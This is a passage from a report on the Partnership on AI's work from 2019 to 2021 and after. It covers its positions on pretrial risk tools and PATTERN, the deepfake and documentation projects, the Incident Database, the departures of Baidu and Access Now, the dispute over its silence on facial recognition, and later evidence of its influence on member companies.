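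The objection about legitimacy is stronger. A list of minimum requirements for "responsible deployment" implies that a tool meeting them would be acceptable, which the Media Lab group disputed. Within days, Arnold Ventures, which had developed one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, welcomed the report. In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), it agreed with PAI's principles and described how open it had been about its own tool, but left out PAI's judgement that no existing tool met the standard.

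Ochigame also points out that none of PAI's major companies sold pretrial tools, so criticism of the tools did not hurt the companies. Facial recognition would have been a much more awkward subject, because all five founding companies worked in that market. Alice Xiang, a PAI researcher, told VentureBeat that PAI had chosen criminal justice because people's liberty was at stake. That is a good reason, but the report cannot show whether PAI would have been as blunt about a product its funders sold.

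### PATTERN and the end of S.B. 10

A year later PAI opposed using PATTERN, a tool for predicting rearrest, to help choose which federal prisoners to transfer to home confinement during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 26 March 2020, US Attorney General William Barr had told the federal prison service to consider PATTERN scores as one factor and not to give priority to anyone rated above "minimum" risk. According to PAI, an earlier version of the tool had given the minimum rating to 7% of Black men and 30% of white men.

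PAI's staff set out the objections that April in *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*. PATTERN's general score did not separate rearrests, largely for low-level offences, from real danger to the public, and its developers had not tested it on people sent home early or during a pandemic. It also did not account for illness, so a young prisoner with diabetes and a record of minor offences could lose priority. By then the prison service had moved 1,576 people to home confinement, just over 1% of those at risk.

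This was a firmer position than the 2019 report's, but like that report, it criticised a government and did not represent the views of any member. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* had already objected to the use of PATTERN. PAI lists its paper among the year's achievements but does not report any change in the policy.

S.B. 10 never took effect. The bail bond industry funded a referendum that put it on hold, and in November 2020 Californians rejected the law by 56.4% to 43.6%, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020). The vote kept cash bail, but courts still use pretrial risk assessment tools, as the Judicial Council of California confirms in a letter to the state senate, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025*. A separate 2019 law requires these tools to be validated at least every three years and requires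 annual reports on their accuracy by gender, race and ethnicity. Those duties resemble parts of PAI's tenth requirement, but the resemblance alone does not show that PAI influenced the law.

### Other projects

The Deepfake Detection Challenge was a contest to build software that could recognise videos with artificially altered faces. Companies including Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft ran it, and PAI worked on it with the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS. According to *Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Euler Video Magnification* (2021), 2,265 teams competed for $1 million using 124,000 real and fake videos. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) explains that the organisers paid actors to appear in the videos and tested entries on videos the contestants had never seen. The best reported accuracy was 82.56%, apparently on the public test set, and performance on the hidden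 videos was lower.

PAI drew six recommendations from the contest in March 2020. In June, PAI and First Draft, a nonprofit that studied misinformation, published twelve principles for labelling manipulated media. *Unmasking Deep Fakes* was among the papers that still used the contest's videos to train detectors in 2025. PAI has since moved towards disclosure, with a 2023 framework for companies that make or distribute synthetic media. According to PAI, eighteen of the framework's supporters had submitted case studies on using it by 2025.

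ABOUT ML aimed to make it normal for developers to document their machine learning systems, so that outsiders could see how the systems were built. In March 2020 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended it to Congress as a model for government agencies. *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's timeline of its first ten years, dates the main reference document to 2021 and three trials, with the UN's humanitarian office and the companies Intuit and Biologit, to 2022. Three trials fell far short of the industry-wide norm PAI wanted. PAI's review of 2025 no longer mentions ABOUT ML, but the work on documentation continues, now for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products.

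In February 2020, PAI followed up its 2019 interviews on explainable machine learning with a one-day workshop on making explanations useful to people other than engineers. Developers, designers, policymakers and lawyers worked in groups of five or six. Their definitions of a good explanation mostly agreed that it depends on the setting, the people affected and the purpose, and that it should reduce a model to "digestible chunks". This supported the view that no abstract score of explainability would be enough by itself. PAI presented the findings at two research workshops that year. The findings dealt with the companies' own practice more directly than the criminal justice work had.

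SafeLife came closest to what the safety group had envisioned in its charter. It is a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which patterns grow and die according to simple rules. An AI agent has to complete a task without needlessly destroying what is around it. In October 2020 PAI opened a public leaderboard for researchers to compare their agents. SafeLife does not appear in PAI's ten-year timeline or its review of 2025.

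The AI Incident Database, which PAI launched in November 2020, collects reports of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. PAI compared it to the records that aviation authorities keep to help others avoid repeating failures. It opened with more than 1,000 reports. A company planning a translation service could search for "translate" and find Incident 72, in which a social media user was reportedly arrested after software turned "good morning" into "attack them". The database depends on what people notice and submit, so it cannot show how often AI fails. A representative of the XPRIZE Foundation, a PAI member, maintained the database, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate nonprofit, later took over running it.

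## The departures of 2020 and the dispute over PAI's influence

Two Partners left PAI in 2020. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, cited financial reasons. Access Now, an international digital rights group, left because it had concluded that PAI was not changing its member companies.

### Baidu

The Partnership on AI (2018) announced on 16 October 2018 that Baidu had joined, and called the company its first member from China. The marketing publication WARC pointed out that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology already belonged, so Baidu was the first Chinese company to join. Baidu's AI specialists were to take part in the working groups, and the Partnership on AI described the company's admission as the start of its own entry into China. Lyons said that any conversation about the future of AI was incomplete without China.

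Baidu joined PAI at an awkward time, when technology was central to a trade war between the United States and China, as CNN (2018) reported. The Trump administration was accusing Beijing of stealing American companies' secrets, and China had banned some of the companies already in PAI.

By June 2020 Baidu had left PAI, which then had no Chinese member companies. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a summary of a Wired article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, says Baidu blamed PAI's high fees and its own financial troubles. The experts Wired consulted thought tension between the United States and China was a bigger factor. Lyons repeated the financial explanation and said Baidu hoped to return in 2021, according to IndiaAI, an Indian government portal. Baidu said it was discussing a renewal.

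Wired estimated that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership, which fits the seven gifts of $400,000 in PAI's tax return for 2020. Baidu could afford that, since $400,000 would have been less than 0.003% of its 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion, but a company that is cutting costs may still drop a membership it does not find useful. The political explanation for Baidu's departure rests mostly on timing. The US government had recently put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts their business with American firms, and an American-led consortium may have looked like a poor place for a Chinese company to be.

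Baidu is not listed among the Partners in the Partnership on AI's report for 2025. One bad year explains why Baidu left in 2020 better than why it stayed away afterwards, so cost was probably not the only reason. Baidu's departure left PAI trying to work out good practice for a worldwide industry without any of the large Chinese developers.

### Access Now's letter

Access Now had joined about a year before it left. In its joining announcement, it looked forward to helping "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harm to human rights. It regarded ethical principles as only a first step that needed to be backed by binding safeguards. It knew the subject well, since Access Now's Fanny Hidvegi sat on the expert group that had written the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI.

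The Tenets did not offer this, so Access Now was hoping to turn PAI into a different sort of organisation. Some disappointment was predictable, but its complaints may still be valid.

Access Now resigned in a courteous letter dated 13 October 2020, thanking PAI for a good learning experience. It made three claims in the letter, which need different kinds of evidence.

Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI, but gave no examples. Nonprofits still made up more than half the members, but they may have been losing influence to PAI's growing staff, who wrote its main policy papers. VentureBeat noted that PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to these papers, so outsiders could not tell how much the nonprofits had shaped them.

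Later membership gives the claim some support. The 2025 list still includes the ACLU, the AI Now Institute and the free expression group Article 19, but not EFF, Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch. These three may have left for many different reasons, but PAI no longer has several of the groups whose membership had been its best answer to early critics such as O'Neil.

Access Now also said it had not found that PAI changed the attitude of member companies or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. After a year in PAI, it could judge the consultation well, because it was one of the groups the companies would have consulted. It was much less able to judge what had changed inside the companies, where it might never have heard about a new internal rule.

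Access Now's remaining claim was that PAI's members disagreed too radically for their joint work to match Access Now's own positions. Access Now supported assessments of how a technology affects human rights, and "red lines" that no use may cross. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. An organisation that includes sellers of a technology is unlikely to call for a ban on it, so PAI's membership nearly guaranteed that this claim would be true. The claim was a good reason for Access Now to spend its time elsewhere, but it would have been true even if PAI had been making the companies considerably more careful.

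### Facial recognition

PAI's members were on both sides of the argument about facial recognition. According to VentureBeat, Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while the ACLU, Amnesty and EFF had led or supported bans in cities, state legislatures and Congress.

PAI held a series of workshops on facial recognition between September 2019 and January 2020. The resulting paper, *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems*, came out on 19 February 2020 and explains the technology to policymakers. A system converts a face into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features, and compares this with the templates of known people. In verification, the system checks one face against one stored identity, for instance to let someone into a secure building. In identification, it searches a whole database for possible matches, and its use by police and governments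 has worried the public most.

Each comparison produces a match score, typically between 0 and 1, and the system reports a possible match when the score exceeds a threshold that people have set. Lowering the threshold makes the system suggest more of the wrong people but miss fewer of the right ones. A score of 0.95 does not mean that the match is 95% certain, and the same score can mean different things in Amazon's system and Microsoft's. A police officer who did not know this could easily put too much trust in a match.

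Lawmakers needed this sort of help. PAI gives the example of San Francisco, which had to amend its facial recognition ban because the ban had accidentally made city employees' iPhones illegal.

PAI explained facial recognition in the paper but called recommendations on its use "out of the scope" and gave policymakers a list of questions to ask. Ten months earlier, PAI had set requirements for training and audits in its criminal justice report. Now it only suggested asking how users of facial recognition are trained, how often the system is tested, and whether accuracy is reported separately for different groups.

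Disagreement among the members does not fully explain the change. The facial recognition paper carries the same disclaimer about members' views as the criminal justice report, and in it PAI adds that it "makes independent determinations". PAI therefore already had a way to publish recommendations that some members might dislike, and had used it against pretrial tools, which none of its major companies sold. This is probably the critics' best evidence, though it is circumstantial. Neither Access Now nor VentureBeat reported that any company had asked PAI to hold back, and PAI may have feared that taking either side would cause members on the other to leave.

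In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to American police. The timing suggests that they were responding to the protests, and Lyons did not credit PAI with the decisions in the replies that VentureBeat published.

### Lyons's replies

Lyons's main answer to Access Now was that PAI needed more time, because it had been running programmes for only two years and changing an industry's practice was slow. This was a fair answer, but it was also a forecast. She hoped some of the work with companies would come to fruition over the following year, but she named no result that anyone could later use to judge the forecast.

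Lyons also said that corporate members had already made "incremental choices" because of their involvement, and cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. But the two companies had helped to run that contest, and paying for research into other people's fake videos did not oblige them to change their own practices. She thought that PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with those problems internally. That would have been better evidence, but she declined to name the companies, so outsiders could not check it.

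On facial recognition, Lyons said PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact, and would not always be in the best position to take a stance. She offered no evidence that facial recognition was such a case. It is hard to see why PAI would be better placed to judge pretrial tools, since several of its largest members knew far more about facial recognition than about them. In every position it had taken by then, on pretrial tools, PATTERN and visas for researchers, PAI had asked governments to change what they did.

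Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. The week before, an antitrust subcommittee of the House of Representatives had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies that had used AI and the purchase of AI startups to extend their advantage. All four had people on PAI's board. PAI did have a "shared prosperity" initiative, which looked at how to distribute wealth and power more equally.

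### Evidence from after 2020

People who say that PAI has "no teeth" may mean that its members take on no binding duties, that nobody monitors them or penalises breaches, or that PAI will not oppose products its members sell. The Tenets impose no binding duties or penalties, and Lyons did not argue otherwise. The main evidence on whether PAI would oppose members' products concerns facial recognition. Lyons disputed that PAI needed teeth, arguing that it could change companies by persuading and helping them.

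The best evidence for her side came two years later and concerns data enrichment, in which AI developers pay people to label data and check what models produce. These workers are often in poor conditions, far from the companies that use the results. PAI published recommendations on their treatment in 2021, and DeepMind then worked with PAI to apply them. *Best practices for data enrichment* (Paterson and Hawkins, 2022), DeepMind's own account, describes how the company tried the new practices on a few projects before extending them to the whole organisation. Under these practices, DeepMind's researchers should run a pilot before each data project, give workers a reliable way to communicate with them, and pay everyone above the local living wage.

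*Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at DeepMind*, a PAI case study by Jindal, describes the practical material behind the guidelines, including a spreadsheet of living wages and a checklist for writing good instructions. The Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes two of the rules. DeepMind forbids its staff to reject large batches of work without a reason, since such rejections can deprive workers of wages and damage their ratings on a platform. It also uses vendors only in regions where workers receive cash, not vouchers. The Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps* reports that some researchers worried about the cost and the extra time, but DeepMind adopted the guidelines anyway.

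These rules cost DeepMind money and limit what its staff can do, so they count as a real change in a company's practice and show that Access Now's verdict did not remain true. But this report's only sources on them are PAI and DeepMind, one of PAI's founders, and neither has published an outside check on whether the workers received what the rules entitle them to. The rules also cover only one company's treatment of its suppliers' workers, a much less threatening subject than whether it should sell a product.

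Other claims of influence come only from PAI. In its ten-year timeline, PAI says that Meta cited PAI's guidance on responsible publication when it released OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2022. The citation does not show that Meta did anything differently. PAI also says that conversations at a 2019 members' meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose technical standard records where an image or video came from. That influence could be more important than any of PAI's reports, because Adobe and OpenAI have since built the standard into their image generators. But it is very hard to verify, since the coalition might have formed without PAI.

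PAI came closer to monitoring its members with its 2023 framework for synthetic media (images, sound and video generated or altered, usually with AI). Supporters of the framework had to write a case study on how they applied it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's interview with PAI, *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* The first group of eleven included Adobe, OpenAI and TikTok, and PAI published studies from Meta and Microsoft in November 2024 (Partnership on AI, 2024). Google contributed to the final round, which appears in PAI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*.

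In *From Principles to Practices* (2024), Leibowicz and Cardona, two members of PAI's staff, review the first eleven studies. They write that PAI could not make anyone follow its guidelines but could enforce the duty to report. They also agree that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to stave off regulation.

A duty to report goes beyond anything in the Tenets, but the organisations wrote their own studies and had considerable freedom over what to include. Some described a general policy, while others explained a single decision, such as the Canadian broadcaster CBC's choice not to use AI to disguise a news source. PAI pressed for more detail, and Leibowicz and Cardona doubt that a voluntary exercise will be enough to get companies to share their difficult decisions on a large scale.

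Their review also criticizes a member's product. OpenAI had stopped its image generator, DALL·E, from depicting public figures such as Barack Obama. Leibowicz and Cardona write that this prevents harm but also stifles satire, and they ask OpenAI to be more open about how it weighed the two. The criticism is mild, but it goes further than PAI had gone over facial recognition.

In 2026 PAI announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will be able to report their actions and the results, and an annual report that will assess those results. PAI says the field now needs evidence that commitments are "being kept". Critics had been saying the same about PAI itself since 2016. PAI will invite organisations to contribute and has announced no penalty for those that fall short. Outsiders and people from PAI's own community will help to guide the assessment. The plan may eventually provide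 the monitoring that PAI has lacked, but it is not yet evidence that PAI has influence.

PAI never asked its members to hire external safety auditors. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have now agreed to do so by 31 December 2026, under a White House accord signed that September (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". An outside auditor could provide the independent check that the Tenets lack, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit.

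### A new director

Two months after Access Now resigned, PAI announced that Lyons was leaving too. The Partnership on AI's *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020), dated 16 December, set her departure for 31 January 2021. Lyons gave a new opportunity and personal commitments as her reasons, and the statement does not connect her decision with the dispute. She wrote that PAI had grown from an experiment into "a lasting institution" and had influenced positive outcomes in companies, governments and nonprofits, but she gave no examples of those outcomes. Horvitz, still chair of the board, highlighted the AI Incident Database and the work on responsible publication among the achievements of her three years.

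Rebecca Finlay, a vice-president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and a member of PAI's board, took over as acting executive director while the board searched for a permanent successor. In her letter introducing the 2020 annual report, she praised the year's successes in building consensus and promised to renew PAI's strategy in consultation with the Partners. PAI appointed her chief executive later in 2021.
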